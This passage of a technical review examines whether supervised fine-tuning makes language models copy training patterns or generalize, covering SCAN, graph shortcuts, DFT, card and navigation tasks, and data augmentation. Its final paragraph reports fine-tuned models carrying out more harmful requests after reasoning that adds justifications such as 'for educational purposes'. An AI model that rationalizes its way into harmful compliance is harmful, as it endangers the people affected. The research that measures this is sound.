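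Rewarding correct outputs would not help either if training used the same five commands, because both models would receive the full reward. Something else has to determine which model training produces, and it could be the architecture, what the model learned in pretraining, the path training happens to take, or more data. Adding "look twice" to the training set would only lengthen the list of fragments, but with enough verbs, the rule may become easier for a network to learn than the list.

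*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of statistical generalization, gives a cleaner case. A model learns strings of a's and b's, such as aabb, that follow two rules: the counts are equal, and the a's come first. If the model is then given the opening "abaa", which already breaks the second rule, it could still follow the first by adding b's until the counts are equal. Two models can match the training distribution perfectly, on unlimited data, and still differ in whether they do this, because the opening has a probability of zero and contributes nothing to the loss. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) treats this as a kind of compositional generalization, though the ungrammatical opening makes it further from the training data than "jump twice".

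A model can still handle some new inputs by swapping familiar fragments. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) worked out which ones in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. In their basic task, one function combines the first two tokens of an input, and a second combines the result with the third token. If two opening pairs have given the same answer with the same third token, a learner can guess that the pairs are interchangeable and swap one for the other in new inputs. Chang and colleagues define the coverage of a training set as the inputs that a learner can reach from the training examples through such swaps.

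They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 examples with 50 possible tokens. Accuracy on covered inputs rose with the number of contexts that supported the swap. On inputs outside the coverage, it stayed at about 2%, the chance rate for 50 tokens, however long training continued. But these functions were random lookup tables, so no learner could have worked out the missing entries, and the 2% does not show that the models overlooked a rule. In SCAN, by contrast, "twice" does the same thing to every verb, so a learner that assumes this can generalize beyond the fragments it has seen.

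### A shortcut through the correct answer

Even without new combinations, a model can fail to learn a task that its training data fully specify. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a graph puzzle. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central node, and the goal is the end of one of them. The model receives the centre, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the nodes from the centre to the goal.

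A small Transformer, GPT-2 Large and Mamba (a non-Transformer network) all fitted a training set of 200,000 examples. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than picking a path at random, which is right half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five.

Teacher forcing explains the failure. Once the model has the correct first step as input, it can find every later node by looking up the next connection in the list, without knowing where the goal is. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. When they gave the models a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed the wrong path to its end. Only the first step requires finding the way back from the goal, and once the model has learned the shortcut, the later tokens no longer help it learn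 to do that. More data would not remove the shortcut, because it works on every graph.

Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the loss and the graphs the same but reversed the target, so that the model wrote the path from the goal to the centre. Even models without pretraining then learned the task. Solving the puzzle would also have minimized the ordinary loss, so the obstacle was the search for a solution during training. Hiding the correct earlier tokens worked on some of the easier graphs, but usually made the task too hard for the models to fit even the training set.

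The SCAN model that misread "after" used a similar cue when it received the correct RTURN. But in SCAN, calculating the first action from the command takes only a few steps, so the shortcut should do much less harm.

### Fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, make a more direct case against the loss by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to an output y, and y* the target. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training adjusts the model, can be written as a sum over all possible outputs in which only the target counts:

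$$\nabla L = -\nabla \log \pi(y^*|x) = -\sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)$$

The symbol **1**[y = y*] is 1 for the target and 0 for anything else. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y|x) changes nothing, but turns the sum into an average over outputs that the model samples itself:

$$\nabla L = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y|x)}\;\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\;\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

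The policy gradient, a basic reinforcement learning method, follows the average of the reward times ∇ log π(y|x). SFT amounts to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the exact target and an extra weight of 1/π. This weight is 2 for a target with probability 0.5 and 100 for one with probability 0.01. Wu and colleagues argue that the large weights make training unstable and lead the model to overfit rare targets.

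Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, treating that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. This cancels the weight, so training raises the probability of the target token instead of its logarithm.

The weight of 100 sounds more alarming than it is. The model would sample a target with probability 0.01 only once in a hundred tries, so the average push is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and SFT computes that push directly without any sampling. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, calculate the effect on a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability p. The size of the push is 1 − p for ordinary SFT and p(1 − p) for DFT:

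| Probability of target token | Weight 1/p | Push in SFT | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The push in SFT never exceeds 1. What DFT changes is the emphasis, because it almost ignores tokens that the model considers very unlikely.

### Where DFT helps

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

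| Model | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT also helped with code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%. On three sets of mathematics problems with images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.4 to 1.9 points higher with DFT than with SFT. SFT did better on factual questions, raising accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

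In one experiment, Wu and colleagues sampled about 140,000 correct solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and trained the same model on them in two ways. Ordinary rejection fine-tuning reached 23.97% and DFT reached 35.43%. The training text was the same, so the difference came from the loss. Some of the difference may reflect less random outputs rather than better reasoning, since DFT pushes many token probabilities towards the extremes and the tests used a fairly random sampling setting.

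None of this work tested compositional generalization on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery or CFQ, and there are reasons to doubt that the gains would carry over. A mathematics solution can be worded in many ways, and the tokens that DFT gave the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", so ignoring them does little harm. Li and colleagues got a similar benefit by leaving out tokens with a probability below 0.2, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.67% to 38.16%. But a SCAN output has no filler, and an unlikely token may be the one the model needs in order to learn what "after" means.

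In the 30-token example, DFT would favour the wrong model because it maximizes the sum of the token probabilities, which is 28.76 for the model that misreads "after" and 27 for the model that gets the whole output right. Ordinary SFT slightly favours the correct model, with a loss of 3.16 against 3.29. DFT's derivation concerns whole outputs, but the version that works scores each token separately, as SFT does. When Wu and colleagues instead weighted the loss by the probability of the whole output, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.75%, no better than before training.

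Li and colleagues found that the better loss depends on what the model already knows. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the target tokens in mathematics an average probability of 0.81, and an objective essentially equivalent to DFT outperformed ordinary SFT there. On medical questions, where the average was about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally well. On puzzles with figfonts, typefaces that build large letters out of ordinary characters, the average was about 0.01. Ordinary SFT brought Qwen2.5-7B to 35.2% exact match on these puzzles, while the DFT-like objective left it at 0. For an invented notation such as COGS's logical forms, the average is presumably closer to that of the puzzles than to that of mathematics, which researchers could easily check.

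Later work has modified DFT. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that DFT approximates the reinforcement learning objective more closely than SFT does, but finds that a model trained with DFT drifts steadily from its starting distribution. *GFT* (2026) scales down only tokens below a chosen probability.

### Loss, data or optimization

The loss determines how strongly training corrects unlikely tokens, and the mathematics results show that this can matter a great deal. But it is because of the training data, not the loss, that a rule and a list of fragments fit equally well, so replacing the loss with a reward on the same commands would not separate them. The failure on the graph puzzle is an optimization problem, which Bachmann and Nagarajan solved by changing the order of the target. Small error rates compound into low scores on long outputs under any kind of training.

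If SFT does teach models to copy familiar combinations, the more likely reason is therefore that copying fits the examples and is easier to learn than the rule. The loss doesn't require copying, so a model trained on one dataset could learn to copy while a model trained on another with the same loss could learn to follow the rule.

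## Evidence that fine-tuned models copy training patterns

If a fine-tuned model copies familiar combinations, its wrong answers should contain pieces of the training outputs. Qiu and colleagues found such pieces in a 2022 study of whether larger models handle new combinations better.

### Larger models with similar scores

The study used two families of Google language models, T5 and PaLM, on COGS, CFQ, GeoQuery and a fourth dataset, SMCalFlow-CS. The fourth consists of requests to a calendar assistant, each paired with a program that carries it out. Qiu and colleagues compared three ways of adapting a model to these tasks:

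- Full fine-tuning is SFT that adjusts all of the model's weights. They applied it to T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and to PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion.
- Prompt tuning leaves the weights alone and trains only 100 artificial tokens that go before the input. They applied it to the T5 models.
- In-context learning trains nothing. The model's prompt contains similar training examples, as many as fit in 1,920 tokens, and then the test input. They applied it to PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters.

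These are the exact-match scores in percent, averaged where a test has three splits:

| Test | T5 60M, fine-tuned | T5 11B, fine-tuned | PaLM 62B, fine-tuned | T5 11B, prompt-tuned | PaLM 540B, in-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 88.7 | 89.8 | 93.6 | 89.5 | 58.8 |
| CFQ, MCD splits | 27.8 | 36.7 | 53.4 | 38.1 | 8.4 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 82.5 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 76.6 |
| GeoQuery, MCD-style splits | 68.3 | 67.6 | 72.7 | 81.2 | 63.6 |
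| GeoQuery, longer queries | 40.3 | 38.5 | 44.2 | 41.5 | 57.9 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, two skills combined | 37.4 | 34.8 | 37.6 | 11.2 | 7.1 |

The 11-billion-parameter T5 is about 180 times the size of the smallest T5, but after fine-tuning their scores differ by less than three points on every benchmark except CFQ. On CFQ, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored almost twice as high as the smallest T5, but scores did not rise steadily with size. The 3-billion-parameter T5 averaged 39.4%, more than the 11-billion-parameter one.

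Faults in the data don't seem to explain the flat scores. Qiu and colleagues checked a sample of errors by hand and attributed to such faults only about 15% of those on GeoQuery's compositional splits and 10% of those on the combined calendar requests. However, they trained each model only once per split, and choosing settings such as the learning rate using the smaller models may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage.

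In-context learning improved with model size, but its scores started low. The largest PaLM scored below a fine-tuned T5 with one nine-thousandth as many parameters on every test except longer GeoQuery queries. PaLM's scores depended heavily on which examples were in the prompt. When Qiu and colleagues chose the examples by looking at the correct answer, which no real system could do, PaLM's score on the combined calendar requests rose from 7.1% to 38.7%.

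### A meeting with my team

In SMCalFlow-CS, some training requests create calendar events and others ask about the structure of an organization, such as who someone's manager is. The test requires both skills at once. Only 8, 16 or 32 of the roughly 21,000 training examples combine them, depending on the split.

One test request was "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team". To get the attendees right, the program has to find the current user, look up that person's team in the organization chart and put its members on the event's attendee list:

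- `Event.attendees_? (AttendeeListHasPeople (FindTeamOf (toRecipient (CurrentUser))))`

The smallest T5 wrote exactly this. The largest T5 wrote:

- `Event.subject_? (?= "Team Meeting")`

Running the second program would create an event called "Team Meeting" and invite nobody. The program is a valid calendar command, but the model put the word "team" in the title, which needs only the calendar skill, when the request called for a lookup in the organization chart. Larger fine-tuned models tended to make more errors of this kind.

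On GeoQuery, Qiu and colleagues could measure copying directly because the test queries don't occur in the training set, so any output identical to a training output must be wrong. Larger fine-tuned models produced such outputs more often. Their other errors also tended to contain token sequences that were common in training.

Size did help in other ways. Larger models generally left fewer brackets unbalanced. For "how long is the longest river in the m0", the two smallest T5 models returned the river, while the three larger ones correctly returned its length. Size also had an uneven effect on composition. When asked to "make an event with my manager", the 3-billion-parameter T5 put the manager in the event's title, but the 11-billion-parameter T5 correctly looked the manager up.

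Prompt tuning uses the same target outputs and token-by-token loss as full fine-tuning, but Qiu and colleagues did not see copying increase with model size when they used it. On the MCD-style GeoQuery splits, the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 81.2% with prompt tuning and 67.6% with full fine-tuning. Since the loss was the same, the gap must have to do with how freely training could change the model. Changing the model less isn't always better, though, because on the combined calendar requests prompt tuning scored 11.2% and full fine-tuning scored 34.8%.

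### Changed rules in a card game and on city streets

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, is now the slogan for the case against SFT. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed a rule.

GeneralPoints is a card game in which the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt states which values apply. With an ace, a 3, a king and a 6, the two rules call for different equations:

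- king = 10: (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24
- king = 13: (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24

V-IRL is a navigation task built on real street views. The model follows instructions such as "turn left to face east" by choosing one action at a time. In training, it turns by naming a compass direction, but in the test it must use "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right". Both tasks come in a text version and a version with images.

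Chu and colleagues first gave the model a round of SFT, because reinforcement learning without it failed completely. The untrained model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program could extract no answer. From that shared starting point, they continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. These are the results under the changed rules, in percent:

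| Task | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The GeneralPoints figures are the share of hands solved, and the V-IRL figures are the share of single steps that were correct. More SFT lowered all four scores and reinforcement learning raised them all. The pattern was the same when the appearance of the task changed and the rules did not. After training on black cards, the model's success on red ones fell from 23.6% to 13.7% with SFT and rose to 41.2% with reinforcement learning. After training on routes in New York, its success on a benchmark covering nine cities fell from 16.7% to 11.1% or rose to 77.8%. (That benchmark has 18 routes, so these figures amount to 3, 2 and 14 routes.)

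The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is partly a result of how the task works. An episode ends when the model uses up its attempts at a step, and the example routes all begin with a turn. A model that still answers with compass directions would therefore fail at the first step and never reach the steps where it only has to walk forward. In the version with images, the model completed at most 1% of whole routes even though its per-step accuracy was 45.0%.

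During reinforcement learning, the model could try each hand up to five times, with a message after every failure, whereas each SFT example contained a single correct answer. This gave reinforcement learning another advantage, because the test also allowed repeated attempts. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts in the text version of the card game, the gain from reinforcement learning under the changed rule was 5.99 points with ten attempts but only 0.48 with one. They also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and failure messages, and accuracy under the changed rule still declined. Because these examples still followed only one card rule, the result doesn't justify their conclusion that the fault lies in the nature of SFT and not in the data.

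"Memorizes" is also a strong word for these results. Chu and colleagues define memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but they mainly measure accuracy, not copying. A model that counts the king as 10 in every hand may be working out a new equation each time. If so, it has generalized the training rule too far rather than repeated a stored answer.

### Accuracy that peaks early

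Chu and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning from one starting point. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the comparison at many points during SFT, using the same Llama model and Qwen-2.5-7B. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.) Accuracy under the changed card rule rose early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving. An earlier paper on these experiments, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), gives the scores under the changed rule:

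| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

On this account, reinforcement learning mostly restores an ability that the model had and then lost. It worked only when started from a middle stretch of SFT, where Llama solved about 40–80% of hands under the training rule. Outside that stretch, rewards were nearly all bad or nearly all good, so the algorithm had too little contrast to learn from.

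Of the 234 hands in the test set, Llama got 41 right at its peak, 21 after long SFT, and 36 after reinforcement learning. The fall to 21 is probably real, but the difference between 41 and 36 could easily be chance. In another table of Llama's progress, accuracy drops by a similar amount, from 17.5% to 15.0%, between two neighbouring checkpoints. Qwen's total decline was six hands. The peak score is also probably inflated, because the researchers chose it as the highest of many scores on the changed-rule test. The data therefore support the claim that long SFT hurt Llama under the changed rule, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning stops short of the earlier peak.

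A GeneralPoints answer first lists the numbers on the cards and then gives an equation. Llama got this format right after about 50 checkpoints, and from then on it increasingly failed to write 11, 12 or 13 for the face cards. Its arithmetic was still improving, so it solved more hands overall until about checkpoint 140. After that, its growing tendency to use the card values from training apparently outweighed the better arithmetic.

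Jin and colleagues saw a milder version of the pattern in ordinary use. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on a public collection of reasoning examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its average score on six benchmarks outside the training area fell from a high of 55.26% to 51.11% at the end of SFT, then recovered to 54.64% after reinforcement learning. Results varied widely by benchmark. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the score fell from 61.37% to 52.13% and stayed at 52.31% after reinforcement learning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it fell from 67.14% to 65.71%, then rose to 71.43%. Reinforcement learning may therefore more than reverse the loss on some tasks and recover almost none of it on others, including IFEval, the benchmark that most resembles following a changed rule.

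### Weight directions

To find out what changed inside the models, Jin and colleagues examined their weight matrices, the tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits any such matrix W into three parts:

$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of V are input directions, the singular values in Σ are how much the matrix stretches each one, and the columns of U are the resulting output directions. Training can change the amount of stretching or rotate the directions.

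SFT almost exclusively rotated the singular vectors of the model's weight matrices, while the singular values moved by no more than about 0.005. When the researchers restored the singular values from the model's best point in the final SFT model, accuracy hardly changed under either card rule, but restoring the singular vectors instead changed it a great deal. In Llama, restoring the 768 vectors with the largest singular values, or the 1,024 with the smallest, brought back accuracy under the changed rule. Restoring the top 2,560 undid much of what the model had learned about the training rule. Qwen was less sensitive to restoring the vectors.

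This describes the loss more than it explains it. If the stretching barely changed, nearly all of the fine-tuning must be in the directions, so restoring every direction nearly undoes the fine-tuning. The partial restorations are more informative, because they suggest that some directions matter more for the changed rule than for the trained one. Jin and colleagues also tried a version of SFT that penalizes rotation of the top 512 directions. It nearly always gave higher accuracy under the changed rule, with about the same accuracy under the training rule. But in the matrix they examined, SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning had rotated the directions by almost identical amounts. The size of the rotation therefore can't explain why accuracy fell during SFT and recovered during reinforcement learning, a question they leave open.

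### Training examples that models fail to learn

A model that had memorized its training set would get those examples right. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models do, using ten datasets and Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models, mostly of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model until its training loss levelled off, then tested it on the same examples. On average, the models had not learned 15.3% (± 2.1 points) of the examples. They call this the Incomplete Learning Phenomenon.

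Xue and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions instead of having them reproduce their target outputs. They turned each training example into a question, with the target as the correct option and plausible alternatives as the others. For instance, if the training example described deep learning as a method based on neural networks, the alternatives described it as a rule-based system or a traditional statistical method. The model answered each question five times, and an example counted as unlearned if the share of correct answers was below 0.2, meaning that all five were wrong.

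Multiple choice makes the datasets comparable, but it differs from the format the models trained on. A model might pick the wrong letter and still write the target sentence correctly when given the original prompt. Some examples may have counted as learned through luck, since random guessing among four options would be right at least once in five tries about 76% of the time. The 15.3% is therefore only a rough measure of how much the models failed to absorb.

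Xue and colleagues trace the failures to five causes. The base model may lack knowledge that an example presupposes, or may already assign high confidence to a conflicting claim. The training examples may contradict one another. Training on later examples may overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. Rare or complex patterns, including compositional ones, may get too little training.

Further pretraining on documents about the missing facts raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial benchmarks by 9.4 to 14.1 points, whereas fine-tuning for longer had helped little. For the undertrained patterns, adding passes through the data until validation performance stopped improving raised accuracy by just under two points, for example from 88.2% to 90.1% for Qwen-7B. This is the only result that concerns complex patterns, and Xue and colleagues do not separate compositional patterns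 from merely rare ones.

A fine-tuned model may stick to familiar patterns on new inputs and also get a good number of its training examples wrong. Such a model differs from Evans's second speaker, who knew all hundred sentences but none of their parts, so "copying training patterns" describes its behavior better than "memorizing the training set".

### What bears on composition

Only Qiu and colleagues tested new combinations of known parts. Changing a rule tests something else, because compositional generalization requires every rule in the test to appear in training, and "the king counts as 13" did not. The model has to take the new rule from the prompt and apply it despite long practice with the old one. It also has to calculate with 11, 12 and 13, which it never had to do in training. Passing or failing this test therefore does not establish whether a model can combine familiar skills.

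The ordinary GeneralPoints test is not a compositional test, because most of its hands had probably come up in training. Jin and colleagues used up to 100,000 training examples, but a deck gives only 1,820 four-card hands if suits and order are ignored, and only 715 different sets of numbers when the face cards all count as 10. Researchers could make the test compositional by training on both card rules but leaving out certain pairings, such as a king worth 13 with a 6, and then testing only on hands with those pairings.

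The evidence of copying on compositional tasks comes mainly from older models on GeoQuery and calendar requests. This evidence is direct because the models returned whole training outputs and used one skill where two were needed. But the same fine-tuned models got 80% or more of new GeoQuery templates right and nearly 90% or more of COGS, so copying describes many of their errors but not everything they learned.

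## When supervised fine-tuning does generalize

Several research groups have kept the SFT loss but changed the training examples, the prompts or the length of training. If a model then handles new inputs it failed on before, the loss alone can't have caused the failure.

### Swapping fragments

The most direct change is to put more combinations into the training set. Andreas (2019), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, does this with a program that swaps pieces of existing examples. It treats two fragments as interchangeable if they occur in at least one identical context. A fragment can include part of the command and part of the output. For example, SCAN's "jump" split has these three training pairs:

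- "walk" → WALK
- "jump" → JUMP
- "walk left" → LTURN WALK

Removing "walk" and WALK from the first pair leaves only the arrow, and so does removing "jump" and JUMP from the second. The two fragments therefore share a context. Removing "walk" and WALK from the third pair leaves a template with two gaps, and filling them with "jump" and JUMP gives a new example:

- "jump left" → LTURN JUMP

The program added 395 examples to the 12,620 already in the split. With them, a small recurrent network without pretraining went from 0% to 87% exact match. On another split, where "around right" never occurs in training, it went from 0% to 82%.

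These 2019 results still matter for the dispute because only the data changed. Fu and Liu correctly object that augmentation still trains the model on individual tokens and not on whole outputs. But with the same token-level training, the model scored 0% without the extra examples and 87% with them.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* raises a different objection, that an augmentation method can succeed by recreating test examples, so the model no longer needs to generalize. In Andreas's experiment, 5% of the "jump" test commands turned up among the added examples. Even if the network got all of those right, it must have got about 86% of the others right, so it did generalize. However, the first step from "jump" alone to "jump left" came from the swapping rule, which a person wrote. Lake and Baroni had already achieved a similar score by adding longer "jump"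 commands themselves, but Andreas's program produces such commands without any information about the test.

Swapping works less well on questions that people wrote. On GeoQuery, it raised exact match from 39% to 49% for database queries that don't occur in training. On Scholar, a similar dataset whose queries share few parts, accuracy stayed at 3%. Some swaps also produce nonsense, such as a question about "the population of the area of the largest state", although Andreas judged 98 of 100 generated GeoQuery examples accurate.

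Later work has extended the idea to language models. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) swaps larger fragments and also applies the method to examples in a model's prompt. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) combines a model's answers to simple subproblems into targets for larger ones, then trains the model to solve the larger problems directly.

*Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) compares fine-tuning on 4,000 examples that each require several skills with fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 simpler examples. Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered an instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B's score on complex requests from 45.4 to −11.4, while the 4,000 examples brought substantial gains. The two sets may also differ in answer quality, so the number of skills per example may not explain the whole gap.

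### Prompts that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reused the card game on which Chu and colleagues had seen SFT fail when the face cards changed value. They added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on targets that contained only the answer, always with the same instructions. Qwen then solved 98% of Sokoban puzzles like those in training, but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example with "1" for up.

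To find out why, Lin and colleagues gave models prompts that asked for digits but accepted only the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right" as answers. A model could succeed only by ignoring the instruction to use digits, and Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still play Sokoban but had learned to ignore the line that lists the moves, presumably because that line had been the same in every training example. This explanation doesn't fit every case. In the equivalent test for the card game, Llama solved 68% of hands, but Qwen solved only 1%.

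Lin and colleagues then varied the prompts. In each Sokoban example, four random words stood for the four moves, and the prompt explained which was which. In the card game, the face cards took several sets of values, such as 8 for all three or 7, 8 and 9. They also tried targets with a chain of thought, and both changes together. These are Qwen's success rates in percent:

| Test | Answers only | Answers, varied prompts | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, varied prompts |
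|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, as in training | 98 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Sokoban, moves named by digits | 0 | 89 | 80 | 98 |
| Sokoban, moves named by mixed symbols | 0 | 84 | 22 | 100 |
| Sokoban, two boxes instead of one | 35 | 33 | 57 | 58 |
| Sokoban, two boxes and a larger grid | 19 | 9 | 28 | 40 |
| Cards, as in training | 61 | 78 | 95 | 96 |
| Cards, all face cards worth 5 | 23 | 71 | 90 | 93 |
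| Cards, face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | 6 | 7 | 86 | 89 |
| Cards, some numbers from 14 to 19 | 2 | 3 | 80 | 84 |
| Cards, five cards instead of four | 0 | 1 | 26 | 29 |

Varied prompts solved renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles. Chain of thought helped with most of the harder puzzles, though it lowered Qwen's score from 64% to 53% on a larger grid with a single box. It also helped with changed instructions, but unevenly, with scores of 80% for digits and only 22% for mixed symbols.

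Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. But on the card values Chu and colleagues used (11, 12 and 13), varied prompts raised Qwen's score only from 6% to 7%, while chain of thought raised it to 86%. When trained only on answers, the model apparently learned to read a card's value from the prompt but couldn't calculate with numbers it had never practised on.

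For the models trained on varied prompts, the test with face cards worth 5 meets the definition of compositional generalization. These models had seen the king, the number 5 and the rule that the prompt sets a card's value, but not a king worth 5. The 71% is therefore evidence that SFT on answers alone can teach a model to recombine known parts. The test with 11, 12 and 13 doesn't meet the definition because those numbers were new. Five-card hands test productivity, and even the best version of SFT solved only 29% of them, compared with 96% of four-card hands.

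Lin and colleagues also penalized changes to the model's weights to keep it closer to its starting point. With the strongest penalty, Llama's score when digits stood for moves rose from 0% to 62%, but its score on ordinary puzzles fell from 92% to 77%. Varying the prompts improved the digit score more, with a smaller loss on ordinary puzzles.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. SFT with both changes beat it on every test in the table, including five-card hands, where reinforcement learning scored 22%. With Llama, however, reinforcement learning did better on five-card hands, by 37% to 23%. The chains of thought used for SFT came from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so the SFT models were imitating a model that reinforcement learning had already trained successfully. In Sokoban, the reward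 was for matching each of an expert's moves rather than for solving the puzzle. Lin and colleagues also chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves, which probably inflates all the figures.

### Accuracy that falls and then recovers

The length of training can also change the verdict on SFT. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written the solutions, and a program had checked the answers. One pass through the data took 80 training steps, and the full run made eight passes. These are average scores over three runs, in percent:

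| Benchmark | Before | Step 20 | Step 80 | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

After one pass of training on mathematics, the model followed instructions worse than at the start, but after eight passes it followed them better. Ren and colleagues call this a dip-and-recovery pattern. A researcher who stopped after one pass would conclude that the training had harmed the model's ability to follow instructions.

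Part of the dip may come from responses that were cut off before they finished. On the science questions, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 at step 20, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many responses at step 20 probably reached it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to write at length and only later learns to use the extra text to check and correct its work.

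Jin and colleagues saw the reverse order in the card game, where accuracy under the changed rule rose early and then fell. Their training data followed a single card rule, whereas Ren and colleagues used thousands of different problems with long solutions. Longer training alone is not a remedy, however, because Ren and colleagues also produced a late decline when they trained for 16 passes at double the usual learning rate and never lowered it.

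Repetition helped, though. With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000 examples. If SFT mainly stored individual examples, eight passes through the smaller set should have done worse. Eight passes through the full set gave 63.3%, although they also used larger batches.

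The quality of the solutions mattered at least as much as the schedule. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on four sets of about 20,000 examples:

| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 |
| Mathematics, long chain of thought | 95.1 | 55.1 |
| Same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 |
| Same problems, human-written solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 |
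| Countdown, long chain of thought | 91.5 | 43.8 |

Training on the human-written solutions, which were short and often skipped steps, made the model worse even at mathematics. Training on Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the one Chu and colleagues used, raised the model's programming score, so training on a narrow task can improve performance on a different one. Ren and colleagues attribute the gain to the procedures in the chains of thought, such as trying an option, checking it and going back.

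The gains also depended on the base model. After training on the same mathematics data, Qwen3-4B rose from 14.6% to 37.9% on the science questions, but Qwen3-1.7B fell from 14.3% to 9.4%. The smaller model still averaged 28,200 tokens per science answer at the end of training, so it may never have got past the stage of overly long answers. Size doesn't fully explain this, because training on Countdown barely improved the mathematics performance of InternLM2.5-20B, which was larger than the Qwen models but weaker to begin with.

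Some abilities got worse. On 300 harmful requests, the share that Qwen3-14B fully carried out rose from 20.0% to 53.7% after training on long chains of thought, compared with 23.3% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning. The reasoning often contained a justification such as "for educational purposes" before the harmful answer. A rule-based detector found such justifications in 67.3% of responses, up from 6.3% before training. Some models also recovered only partially. Granite-4.1-8B's IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and was back up to only 42.3% by the end of training.

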